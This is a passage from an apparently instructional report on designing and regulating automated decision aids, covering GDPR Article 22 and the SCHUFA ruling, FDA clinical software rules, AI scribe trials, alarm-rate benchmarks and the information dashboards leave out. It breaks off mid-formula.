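Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* reports that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions cover explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. A country could therefore authorise automated benefit decisions by statute.

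The word "solely" seems to exclude any tool whose output goes to a caseworker. The court removed much of that exclusion in its judgment on SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for an explanation, the company disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

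The CJEU disagreed, ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's factual finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It was also concerned about a gap in protection. People who face an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic, but if only the bank's action counted as the decision, applicants would have to ask a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU left a German judge to decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

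This ruling matters to suppliers because the duty to comply falls on the company that produces the score as well as on the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, human involvement at the banks made no difference because the people there followed the scores for almost all credit decisions.

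Under this reasoning, the legal status of the benefits tool depends on how caseworkers use it. Suppose the tool shows a likelihood of eligibility beside each name. In one town, caseworkers read the files and grant a third of the applications with low scores, so the score is one piece of evidence among several. In another town with the same software, caseworkers refuse 98 out of 100 low-scoring applications. There, the score is probably an automated decision, and the office needs one of the exceptions.

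A ranked list without scores is harder to classify, because it determines the order in which cases are handled, not their outcome. A low position could still leave a sick person without income for months, which a court might well consider significant. Summaries are further from the facts of SCHUFA, since a summary isn't a probability. The judgment doesn't settle the case of a caseworker who decides from the summary without opening the file. That caseworker relies on the machine at least as heavily as the banks did, and the summary may have left out a sentence that mattered.

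### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinical decisions, if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results and guidelines.
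3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

The exemption thus covers even software that recommends an action, as long as the doctor can check the reasons. In *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how it reaches its results and how they validated it. The software should also show the doctor the relevant facts about the patient and point out any that are missing. The FDA doesn't extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in an emergency has too little time to check the reasons.

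In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA expected exempt software to offer several options, partly because people tend to accept a single answer without examining it. But under the 2026 version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

None of this binds a benefits office. The same statute separately excludes administrative software for health-care facilities from the FDA's device rules, such as software for determining eligibility for health benefits. Similar work puts the benefits office's tool on the EU's high-risk list.

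The review test is still worth borrowing. A summary passes easily if each sentence links to the page of the file it came from. The list ranked by likely eligibility passes only if the caseworker can find out why one applicant ranks 12th and another 40th, and has time to look. If the model produces only a number, she can't review the ranking, and the list fails.

### The human decider as a loophole

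All of these rules give a provider some reason to put a person at the end of the process. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed software and shifting blame from the agency and its supplier to the caseworker. A rule against "solely" automated decisions also gives an office a reason to add somebody who merely signs. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, followed by a public review.

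Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise the assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, because it can just as easily combine their weaknesses. They list nine roles a person might have in such a system, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected and bearing liability. They want lawmakers to specify the role and then give the person what it requires. At the benefits office, a caseworker who is there to catch errors needs the files and enough time, while one who is there only to bear liability needs only to sign.

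The objection applies to the AI Act because of when the exemption is assessed. The European Commission exempts the summary partly because the case handler must review the reports, but the provider makes that assessment before the product goes on the market, and the office decides later how many caseworkers to employ. With three caseworkers on 35-hour weeks, each file gets 21 minutes, which is enough to read ten pages. If the office keeps one caseworker because the tool saves time, each file gets seven minutes. The review is then nearly impossible, but the provider's paperwork still describes it. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they would first have to find out how the office works.

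There is also a good case for lighter rules. Many preparatory tools do dull work, such as translating forms or removing duplicates, and a small office that had to meet the full high-risk duties for each tool might go back to doing the work by hand and make its own mistakes. In the Omnibus, the European Union acknowledged that compliance was more burdensome than expected, and defended simpler registration as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. The experiments on wrong statuses and wrong commands give some support to lighter rules, since people generally coped better with faulty information than with faulty recommendations.

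The two positions conflict less if the exemption depends on the machine's task. Removing exact duplicates is low-risk even if the caseworker is careless, but summarising a medical report is low-risk only if she is careful. Green's objection therefore applies most strongly to the exemption for summaries.

### Where the tests disagree

| What the benefits tool does | AI Act, on the draft guidelines | GDPR Article 22 | FDA's review test, if it applied |
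|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts by date and summarises files that the caseworker reads | Exempt, but registered | The caseworker decides | Passes |
| Does the same, but the caseworker reads only the summaries | Exempt on paper, doubtful in practice | Unsettled | Passes if she could check the file |
| Sorts by likely eligibility | High-risk | Depends on how closely the office follows the order, and on the effect of delay | Passes if she can review the reasons |
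| Recommends granting or refusing, with reasons | High-risk | Depends on how often she follows it | Passes |

The rules differ most on recommendations that come with reasons. Under the AI Act, such a recommendation is high-risk however good the explanation is, while the FDA's test would accept it because of the explanation. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the answer depends on what caseworkers do with the recommendation.

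The rules divide differently when the caseworker doesn't read the file. The FDA's criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable, so a link to the medical report satisfies it even if nobody opens the link. The AI Act requires the caseworker to review the report but relies on the provider to have assessed this beforehand. Only Article 22, as the court read it in SCHUFA, depends directly on what the caseworker does in practice.

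Both European laws apply to the benefits tool, so an exemption under Article 6(3) doesn't protect the office under Article 22. To help assess its legal position, an office can record how often its caseworkers open the file and how often they reach a different result from the one the tool's output suggested.

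## Choosing routine work to automate and measuring the workload

Before anyone builds or buys an aid, they should find out where the operator's time goes now. That means listing her tasks, timing them, marking those that are frequent and follow a fixed rule, and asking what she learns by doing each one by hand. For a ten-hour shift at the pumping station, the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

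| Task | Times a shift | Minutes each | Fixed rule? | What she learns by doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the forty gauges | 10 | 13 | Yes | How the pumps sound and feel |
| Changing over the running pumps | 2 | 5 | Yes | How easily each pump starts |
| Finding out why a pump is losing flow | 1 | 25 | No | How faults show up in the readings |
| Briefing a fitter | 1 | 10 | No | What the last repair turned up |

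Watching a few shifts gives a better list of routine tasks than an interview, because people forget small jobs such as looking up a part number. At least one of those shifts should be a bad one, such as a storm, when the operator may skip half her rounds and spend two hours on one pump. An average over ordinary days would not show this.

A task follows a fixed rule if two operators with the same readings would always get the same result. Reading the gauges follows a fixed rule and takes more than two hours a shift, about three times as long as all the other tasks on the list combined. Changing over the pumps also follows a rule, but an aid could only count the hours each pump has run. Diagnosing a pump that is losing flow follows no fixed rule, so the aid can show last week's readings beside today's and leave the judgment to the operator.

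Engineers used to divide up work with a "Fitts list", which gives each task to whichever of person and machine does it better. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, cites earlier writers who thought this was no longer enough, because it ignores how the two work together and how the operator keeps up her skill and motivation. For example, a Fitts list would give gauge reading to the sensors without accounting for the operator's habit of listening to the pumps on her rounds. A builder who asks what she learns from the task can notice this and split it, so that the sensors take the readings and she still walks one round a shift to listen.

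### Measuring workload

Timing the same tasks before and after operators start using the aid shows whether it saves time. But workload also includes attention and effort, and ten minutes of fault-finding can be more tiring than thirteen minutes of reading gauges, so researchers use questionnaires and secondary tasks as well as time logs.

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the person rates six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly she thinks she did. In the full version, she then picks the item in each of the 15 possible pairs that added more to her workload. An item's weight is the number of times she picked it, from 0 to 5. The score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

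Suppose the operator rates mental demand 70 (weight 5), time pressure 60 (weight 4), effort 50 (weight 3), frustration 40 (weight 2), her own performance 30 (weight 1) and physical demand 20 (weight 0). Her weighted ratings add up to 850, which divided by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 57. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons that set the weights and take the plain average of the ratings, which here would be 45. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

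The questionnaire is cheap and covers aspects of workload that timing can't measure. But it records an opinion that the operator forms afterwards, by comparison with whatever she is used to. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high. Her answers can also be influenced by whether she likes the new screen or fears losing her job because of it.

Survey results are also less reliable when few people reply. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* covers doctors and other clinicians who had started using software that drafts their notes. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, the share reporting burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days, but only 265 of 873 people answered that survey. At Emory, in Atlanta, 62 of 557 answered the final survey. Clinicians who had given up on the software may have been less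 likely to reply.

A secondary task measures spare attention. For example, an operator doing her normal work also presses a button whenever a small light comes on, and slow or missed presses suggest that the main job is taking up most of her attention. The extra task interferes with the work, so it should be used in a simulator rather than on a live station. People also differ in which task they put first, and an operator who prioritizes the light will appear to have a low workload even if she is neglecting her pumps. The operator also needs her eyes for both the light and the screen, so using a tone instead might make the same dashboard appear less demanding.

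Time-logging software records how long people spend in each window or on each job. It doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and it can run for months. But a doctor who leaves a note open during a phone call appears to be writing, and the time an operator spends worrying about a pump may not be recorded.

Logs also need cleaning, which can change the result. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial of note-drafting software at the University of Wisconsin. Work outside working hours at first appeared to fall by about half an hour a day. But the researchers had scaled everyone's figures to an eight-hour day, which produced some extreme values. Without the top 3% of observations, the saving shrank to 0.19 hours (about 11 minutes) and was no longer statistically significant. The saving in time spent on notes remained after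 a similar check, at 0.34 hours (about 20 minutes).

Time logs and questionnaires can lead to different conclusions about the same tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026), a review of 73 sources, describes a study of AI that drafted replies to patients' messages. The clinicians spent as long on their messages as before, but reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. From a time log alone, the hospital would have concluded that the tool did nothing. The study had no comparison group, so the improvement may have had another cause.

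### When the easy work goes

Bainbridge argues that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. A designer automates the work that is predictable enough, and the operator gets what is left, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has planned support for. In the plants she wrote about, an automatic controller ran the process and the operator took over when something went wrong. The operator then needs more skill and less to do than usual, but Bainbridge expects them to have less skill and more to do.

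Operators' timing and fine control deteriorate without practice, so an experienced operator who has only watched for months may overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people more easily recall what they use often. The first operators of an automated plant may get by on what they learned under manual control, but their successors never had that experience.

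An operator who must act at once after hours of watching also has much less context than one in manual control, who has built up predictions and plans from the readings over time. Bainbridge notes that operators in manual control may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process is doing.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

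A machine-on-the-loop aid avoids part of this because the operator still makes every decision and so keeps practising. But she loses practice at whatever the aid calculates. If the dashboard always shows how fast the intake well is filling, she may no longer be able to estimate the rate if the display fails. Bainbridge also speculates that a display can be too easy to read. People remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning, so an operator who reads the display without thinking may learn little about the plant.

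Manual work doesn't guarantee learning either. Requiring operators to keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who records pump readings by hand may therefore know less about the pumps than you would infer from the table of tasks.

The experiments that Bainbridge cites gave mixed results on whether automation helps operators. In a study that A. R. Ephrath reported in a 1980 symposium talk, a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Bainbridge gives no figures for this study. In 1981, Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots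 on autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, which the autopilot was presumably handling. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, pilots on autopilot planned more, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand.

Newer evidence is just as mixed. The laboratory studies behind the lumberjack effect mostly support Bainbridge, but the nuclear simulator study does not. Sucharitrak cites reviews reporting that doctors found fewer adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous) during colonoscopies once they no longer had AI assistance. That fits Bainbridge's argument, though properly showing a loss of skill takes repeated measurements over time.

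These results suggest that automated help is most useful when the operator has too much to do, and least useful when she has time to do the job herself and checks the machine anyway. But operators may rely on it less when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A builder should therefore test the aid on a busy shift before counting on it to help during one.

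Bainbridge suggests letting the operator control the plant by hand for a short period each shift to maintain her skills, or giving her time on a simulator if that is impractical. At the pumping station, the operator could estimate the filling rate from two level readings once a day and compare the answer with the screen.

### What happened when doctors got AI scribes

Some of the best evidence on automating routine work comes from medicine. An AI scribe records the conversation between a doctor and a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks and edits. The doctor still makes the diagnosis, so the scribe is an aid for that decision. It is closer to a human-in-the-loop system for the note, since the doctor has to review the draft.

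In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 238 outpatient doctors from 14 specialties into three equal groups. One group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, one could use Nabla, and one carried on as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024 at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

Compared with the control group, doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). Doctors with DAX cut theirs by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* gives the times behind the Nabla figure. The average note went from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster without a scribe. The difference is 23 seconds a note, or less than eight minutes a day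 for a doctor who writes 20 notes. If the hospital had only compared times before and after, it would have attributed nearly twice as large a reduction to the software.

The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so these averages probably understate how much a scribe saves when a doctor uses it. They are a fair estimate of how much a hospital saves when it offers the software to everybody.

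The effect on well-being looked better than the effect on time. The doctors rated their task load on a four-item scale based on the NASA-TLX, from 0 to 400. Relative to the control group, it fell by about 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla. A broader score for burnout and work environment, from 10 to 50 with higher being better, rose by nearly 3 points with either product. For Nabla, the confidence intervals for task load and exhaustion just included zero.

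So DAX relieved its users at least as much as Nabla did, although it saved them no measurable time. Correcting a draft may be easier than writing a note from memory, even if it takes as long. Another possible reason is that the doctors knew whether they had a scribe and expected it to help. Lukac and colleagues treat the findings on well-being as provisional until larger trials confirm them.

The drafts also contained mistakes. On a five-point scale, the doctors rated the frequency of clinically significant inaccuracies at an average of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, or roughly "occasionally". According to UCLA Health, most of these were omissions or wrong pronouns. The doctors could report only the errors they caught, and an omission is harder to catch than a wrong pronoun because the doctor has to remember what the patient said. The researchers also recorded one mild safety event.

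The Wisconsin trial was smaller and longer, with 66 practitioners, of whom 48 were physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Afshar, Baumann and their colleagues randomly assigned participants to start using the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of the 24 weeks, so everyone eventually got it. The share of participants with high work exhaustion was 56.1% without the scribe and 35.4% with it. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), a summary of the researchers' talk, reports only a trend towards improvement in professional fulfilment. Participants had to be willing to use the software, so the result may not apply to reluctant colleagues.

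The Wisconsin researchers also had a language model grade 7,966 of the notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. These averages are good, but they don't show how many notes contained a dangerous mistake, and a language model may miss errors that a doctor would catch. Afshar and Baumann also warn that the supplier can change the software without notice, so a scribe may not work the same way in week 15 as in week 2.

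In a newer trial, *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteer clinicians use two scribe products in random order. Burnout scores related to work and personal life improved with both. One product saved about three minutes more a day on notes than the other, but "pajama time", the work clinicians do on records in the evening, hardly changed with either. The trial had no group without a scribe, so it can show which product is better but gives weaker evidence that either reduces burnout.

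Larger studies without random assignment suggest similarly modest savings. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who didn't. Over an eight-hour day, the scribe users spent 16 minutes less on documentation but only 13.4 minutes less on electronic records as a whole, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. Some of the saved time may have gone into other work on the same records. Work outside hours did not fall significantly. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* reports that in emergency departments, AI scribes saved 1.6 minutes a note and human scribes saved 3.3 minutes. Neither helped doctors see more patients per hour.

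Demonstrations can show much larger savings than these. In a simulated clinic, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69%, although appointments did not become significantly shorter. Buyers should ask where such a figure comes from and whether it includes time for checking the drafts.

Sucharitrak argues that AI in medicine tends to shift work rather than remove it, from writing to checking and possibly from doctors to nurses and assistants. The scribe trials give some support for the shift from writing to checking, since someone has to read every draft. The shift from doctors to nurses and assistants is still a guess, because hardly anyone has measured the workload of the nurses and assistants. Tests of an aid should therefore time everyone whose work it affects.

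### Alerts as work

An aid's alerts also create work. For each one, the operator has to stop what she is doing, find the readings, decide whether the problem is real, and return to her earlier task. Sucharitrak gives the example of a widely used program that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, an outside test put the program's accuracy at 0.63, while its developers had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Staff have to deal with the resulting false alerts. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that pools earlier research, mentions one study in which sepsis alerts increased workload, but rates the certainty of this kind of evidence as very low.

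Doing without alerts isn't a solution, given how badly people watch for rare events. The process industries have instead tried to set limits on how many alarms one operator should get. Two common references are Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The usual benchmarks for one operator are:

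| Situation | Number of alarms |
|---|---|
| Normal running, recommended | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes |
| Normal running, manageable | 1 to 2 in 10 minutes |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 |
| Alarm flood | More than 10 in 10 minutes, until the rate drops below 5 |

The figures for normal running appear in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005), and the equipment maker ABB cites the limit for upsets. The definition of a flood comes from IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws on both references. The IChemE document also defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. By that definition, a "backup complete" message belongs in a log. An alarm can signal that the operator must act without specifying the action, so it doesn't by itself turn a dashboard into a command display.

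These limits rest more on experience than on experiments. According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, the targets, including a long-term maximum of 12 alarms an hour, come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. They are achievable, but many plants have missed them. In the 2005 survey, about a third of 37 operator consoles met the recommended rate and about another quarter were in the manageable range. *Chemical Engineering*'s *Facts at your Fingertips* reports that operators can handle ten simple alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants.

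A count of alarms doesn't show how many are real. Suppose the pumping station's dashboard checks 1,000 events a day, such as pump starts and sudden changes in a reading, all during the ten-hour shift. Only 1% are real problems. The dashboard detects 95% of the real problems and raises a false alarm for 5% of the harmless events.

- Real problems: 1% of 1,000 is 10, and 95% of those gives 9.5 correct alerts.
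- Harmless events: 5% of the other 990 gives 49.5 false alerts.
- Total: 9.5 + 49.5 = 59 alerts, of which 9.5 ÷ 59, or about 16%, are real.

Five out of six alerts would be false, because harmless events outnumber real problems by 99 to 1, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise that this dashboard catches 95% of real problems and is wrong about only 5% of harmless events. The operator would also miss a real problem every other day on average. The 59 alerts in ten hours work out to about one every ten minutes, which just meets the recommended rate for normal running, so a station can stay within the benchmark while its operator learns that most alerts are false.

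Even if the dashboard caught every real problem, only 17% of its alerts would be real, up from 16%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of harmless events to 1% would leave about 19 alerts a day, roughly half of them real. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to set a stricter limit, which also tends to miss more real problems. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection and false alarm rates at the same setting, and for the number of events a day at her own site.

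### A time budget for the aid

A buyer can use the task list and the alert count to estimate how much time the aid saves over a whole shift. The pumping station's ten rounds took 133 minutes. Ten looks at the dashboard take a little over ten minutes, so the aid saves about 120 minutes.

| Item | Minutes a shift |
|---|---|
| Saved on readings | +120 |
| Spent on alerts | −60 |
| Spent on recovering context | −20 |
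| Left over | 40 |

The 60 minutes allow about one minute for each of the 59 alerts. The 20 minutes are for catching up on what the station has been doing, which the operator used to learn on her rounds and now has to work out from charts. The 20 minutes are a guess within the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge mentions for operators about to take over a process, but a small station may need less.

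How much time the dashboard saves depends mostly on the alerts. If each takes two minutes instead of one, they take 118 minutes in total, and the operator loses 18 minutes per shift compared with having no dashboard. If the builder cuts false alarms to 1% of harmless events, the alerts take about 20 minutes and the operator saves 80. The buyer should therefore time some real alerts during a trial period, from the first sound until the operator returns to her earlier task.

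The 40 minutes will also be broken up, because an alert arrives about every ten minutes. Walking one round per shift to listen to the pumps would take 13 of the 40 minutes.

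## Deciding what a display can leave out

A dashboard saves time partly because it shows the operator less than she would see by checking each gauge. The builder chooses what to leave out, and can easily do so without noticing. He may show an average because one number fits the space, or copy the colour limits from an older product, and as a result some readings no longer reach the operator.

*A Short Introduction to Information-Theoretic Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Chen, 2021) describes most of this processing as many-to-one mapping, in which several different inputs give the same output. A teacher who turns marks out of 100 into letter grades gives many different marks the same letter, so nobody can work back from the letter to the exact mark. A bar chart 1,000 pixels high that covers values up to 10,000 draws about ten neighbouring values at the same height. To judge a display, a builder therefore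 needs to know which different situations look the same on it.

### Seven ways to lose information

Averaging over several units can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose a larger station has five pumps with two bearings each, and the screen shows the average temperature of all ten bearings. If nine are at 60 °C and one is at 110 °C, the average is (9 × 60 + 110) ÷ 10 = 65 °C. This is well below a limit of 90 °C, although one bearing is 20 degrees above it. That bearing would have to reach 360 °C before the average reached the limit. Showing the highest temperature instead would reveal the hot bearing, but has the smaller drawback of hiding changes in the others. If the ventilation fails and nine bearings slowly warm from 60 to 85 °C while the tenth stays at 88 °C, the highest reading doesn't change. Ten small bars side by side would show both faults and take up little more room than one number.

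Averaging over time hides short events. Suppose a motor that normally runs at a load of 100 kilowatts jumps to 400 for one minute because something has jammed the pump. The 15-minute mean is (14 × 100 + 400) ÷ 15 = 120 kilowatts. A motor running steadily at 120 would have the same mean but might need only a note in the log, whereas somebody should look at the jammed pump before it jams again. The builder can distinguish the two cases by showing the highest one-minute value beside the mean. Storing fewer readings instead of averaging would also miss short events, since a chart with one reading every five minutes would catch a one-minute jump only one time in five.

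Sorting readings into colours hides how close each reading is to the limit and how fast it is changing. With a limit of 90 °C, a bearing at 89 is green and one at 91 is red, though they are in nearly the same condition, while bearings at 40 and 89 are both green. A bearing that has been at 89 °C for a year also looks the same as one that has risen from 60 to 89 in the past hour. Showing the temperature and a small trend line next to the colour restores this information.

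A combined index can hide a fault because it mixes different kinds of measurement. Suppose the software scores each pump from 0 to 100 on temperature, vibration, flow and current, and displays the average as "pump health". A pump that scores 80 on everything gets the same health score as one that scores 20 on vibration and 100 on the rest. The second pump may be about to have a bearing fail, while the first is just ageing. Whoever sets the index's weights also decides how much good flow can make up for bad vibration, and the operator may never learn what they chose. Displaying each pump's lowest score, with the name of the measurement, avoids the problem.

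Dropping uncertainty makes a rough estimate look like a measurement. "Well full in 40 minutes" could mean between 35 and 45 minutes, or anything from 15 minutes to two hours, and the operator can't tell which from the single figure. If a fitter takes half an hour to arrive, the narrow range gives her a few minutes to look for the cause before she calls one, but with the wide range she should call at once.

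Hiding stale or missing data can make a failing machine appear to recover. If the flow sensor on pump 3 stops sending at 14:05 and the screen keeps the last value, the line on the chart goes flat, as it would for a healthy pump. An average can be more misleading. Suppose the screen shows the average of ten temperature sensors, and heat destroys the one on the bearing when it reaches 110 °C. If the software then averages the remaining nine, the displayed temperature falls from 65 to 60 °C while the bearing is overheating. Greying out old values and printing "9 of 10 sensors reporting" takes almost no space.

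Showing a commanded state as if it had been measured is the most dangerous of these losses, because the display can be wrong. When the operator presses a switch to close a valve, the dashboard detects the electrical signal and displays "valve closed". If the valve sticks open, the display is false, as happened with a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A position sensor on the valve would show whether it had closed. If the station can't afford one, the builder should at least change the label to "close signal sent" and show the flow downstream of the valve beside it, so that the operator can check.

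### When an omission is harmless

Any of these losses is harmless if and only if the operator would choose the same action with the missing data in front of her.

The 15-minute mean of 120 kilowatts passes this test for a manager checking the electricity bill, because the motor used 30 kilowatt-hours in that time and knowing about the jump to 400 kilowatts wouldn't change that total. The same mean fails for an operator deciding whether to inspect the pump, because the jump could affect that decision. So nobody can say what a display can leave out without naming the decision it is for.

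The rule has to hold in every situation that might arise. A screen that shows only the average temperature of ten bearings leads to the right action whenever all ten are healthy, which could be 364 days a year. A builder who tests it only on ordinary days will find nothing wrong.

Statisticians have a stricter standard, called sufficiency. A summary is sufficient for a question if, once you have the summary, the original data would add nothing to the answer. The mean load is sufficient for calculating the energy used, but not for finding out whether the pump jammed, which you could tell from the minute-by-minute readings.

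A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, explains why no clever software can repair an insufficient summary. Write *X* for the true state of the pump, *Y* for the sensor readings and *Z* for the display, and suppose the software makes the display from the readings alone. Mutual information, *I*, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

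*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

A display can't contain more information about the pump than the readings it came from. It contains the same amount exactly when it is sufficient for the state of the pump. Each stage of processing can lose information, and later stages can't recover it. For instance, if the logger stores only 15-minute means, no program can find a one-minute jump afterwards.

A dashboard can tell operators things they didn't know, even when it only processes existing readings, because a person may not be able to extract the information from forty numbers. The well's filling rate, for example, is calculated from the level readings, so it adds no information in the mathematical sense, but an operator on foot could hardly work it out. The supplier can also add a new source, such as a rainfall forecast.

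*What May Visualization Processes Optimize?* (2015) does not assume that information only shrinks between data and decision, because a human analyst can add "soft" knowledge that was never in the data. Chen gives the example of an average mark of 62%. The teacher who taught the class can guess the spread of marks much better than a stranger could. Similarly, an operator who knows that pump 3 got a new flow sensor on Monday can interpret a strange flow reading better than a relief operator who doesn't. A summary that is safe for the regular crew may therefore be unsafe for a newcomer, so a builder should design for the newcomer.

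### An amber light with two causes

The loss from an insufficient display is easiest to calculate for a single light. Suppose the operator sees only an amber light that comes on when pump 3 is in trouble. In 70% of cases a rag has caught in the pump, and the remedy is to run it backwards for a minute. In the other 30% a bearing is worn, and the remedy is to stop the pump.

If she always treats the likelier cause, she is wrong 30% of the time. Experience can't reduce this as long as the light looks the same in both cases. If she instead varies her response to match the odds, stopping the pump at random in 30% of cases, she is wrong 42% of the time. She wrongly stops a pump with a rag in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of cases and wrongly reverses one with a worn bearing in another 21%.

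Now suppose a worn bearing always makes the pump vibrate and a rag never does. With the vibration reading next to the light, her error rate falls from 30% to zero. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) measures the value of a display by comparing the expected score of a rational agent who has it with the score of the same agent without it. If each correct remedy earns one point, the agent averages 0.7 with the light alone and 1.0 with the vibration reading added, so the reading is worth an average of 0.3 points each time the light comes on. A real operator may gain less because she may miss or misread the reading.

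The value of the vibration reading changes if one mistake costs more than the other. Suppose stopping a pump needlessly costs £100, and running one backwards on a worn bearing costs £5,000. Treating every light as a rag then costs an average of 0.3 × £5,000 = £1,500 per light, while stopping the pump every time costs 0.7 × £100 = £70. Without the reading, the operator should stop the pump every time, even though she will be wrong about the cause in 70% of cases. Adding the reading saves the remaining £70 per light. Whether that justifies a place on the screen depends on how often the light comes on.

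A less reliable reading shows how the rule differs from sufficiency. Suppose the station has a cheap microphone instead of the vibration sensor, and it identifies the cause correctly 60% of the time. Of 100 pumps with an amber light, 30 have a worn bearing and 70 have a rag. The microphone will indicate a bearing for 18 of the 30 and, wrongly, for 28 of the 70, so a rag is more likely even when it indicates a bearing. If both errors are equally bad, the operator does the same thing whatever the microphone indicates, and the builder can leave it out without harm. It would have to be right more than 70% of the time to change what she does. The light alone still isn't sufficient, because the microphone's reading contains some information about the cause.

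But three such microphones can be useful together if their errors are independent, even though a builder who tested them one at a time would have discarded all three. In 1,000 amber lights, all three will indicate a worn bearing for about 65 pumps that have one and 45 that have a rag, so the operator should stop the pump when all three indicate a bearing. This cuts her errors only slightly, from 300 to about 280.

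### The cost of showing everything

The simplest way to satisfy the rule is to show all forty readings in the same size of type. This leaves nothing out, but the operator has to find the reading that matters. Reading all forty at one second each takes 40 seconds. If she had to read the whole list for each of the 59 alerts in the earlier time budget, she would spend 39 minutes a shift on it, and the dashboard would have saved her almost no time.

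Chen puts this trade-off into a formula that he developed with the economist Amos Golan:

benefit ÷ cost = (alphabet compression − potential distortion) ÷ cost

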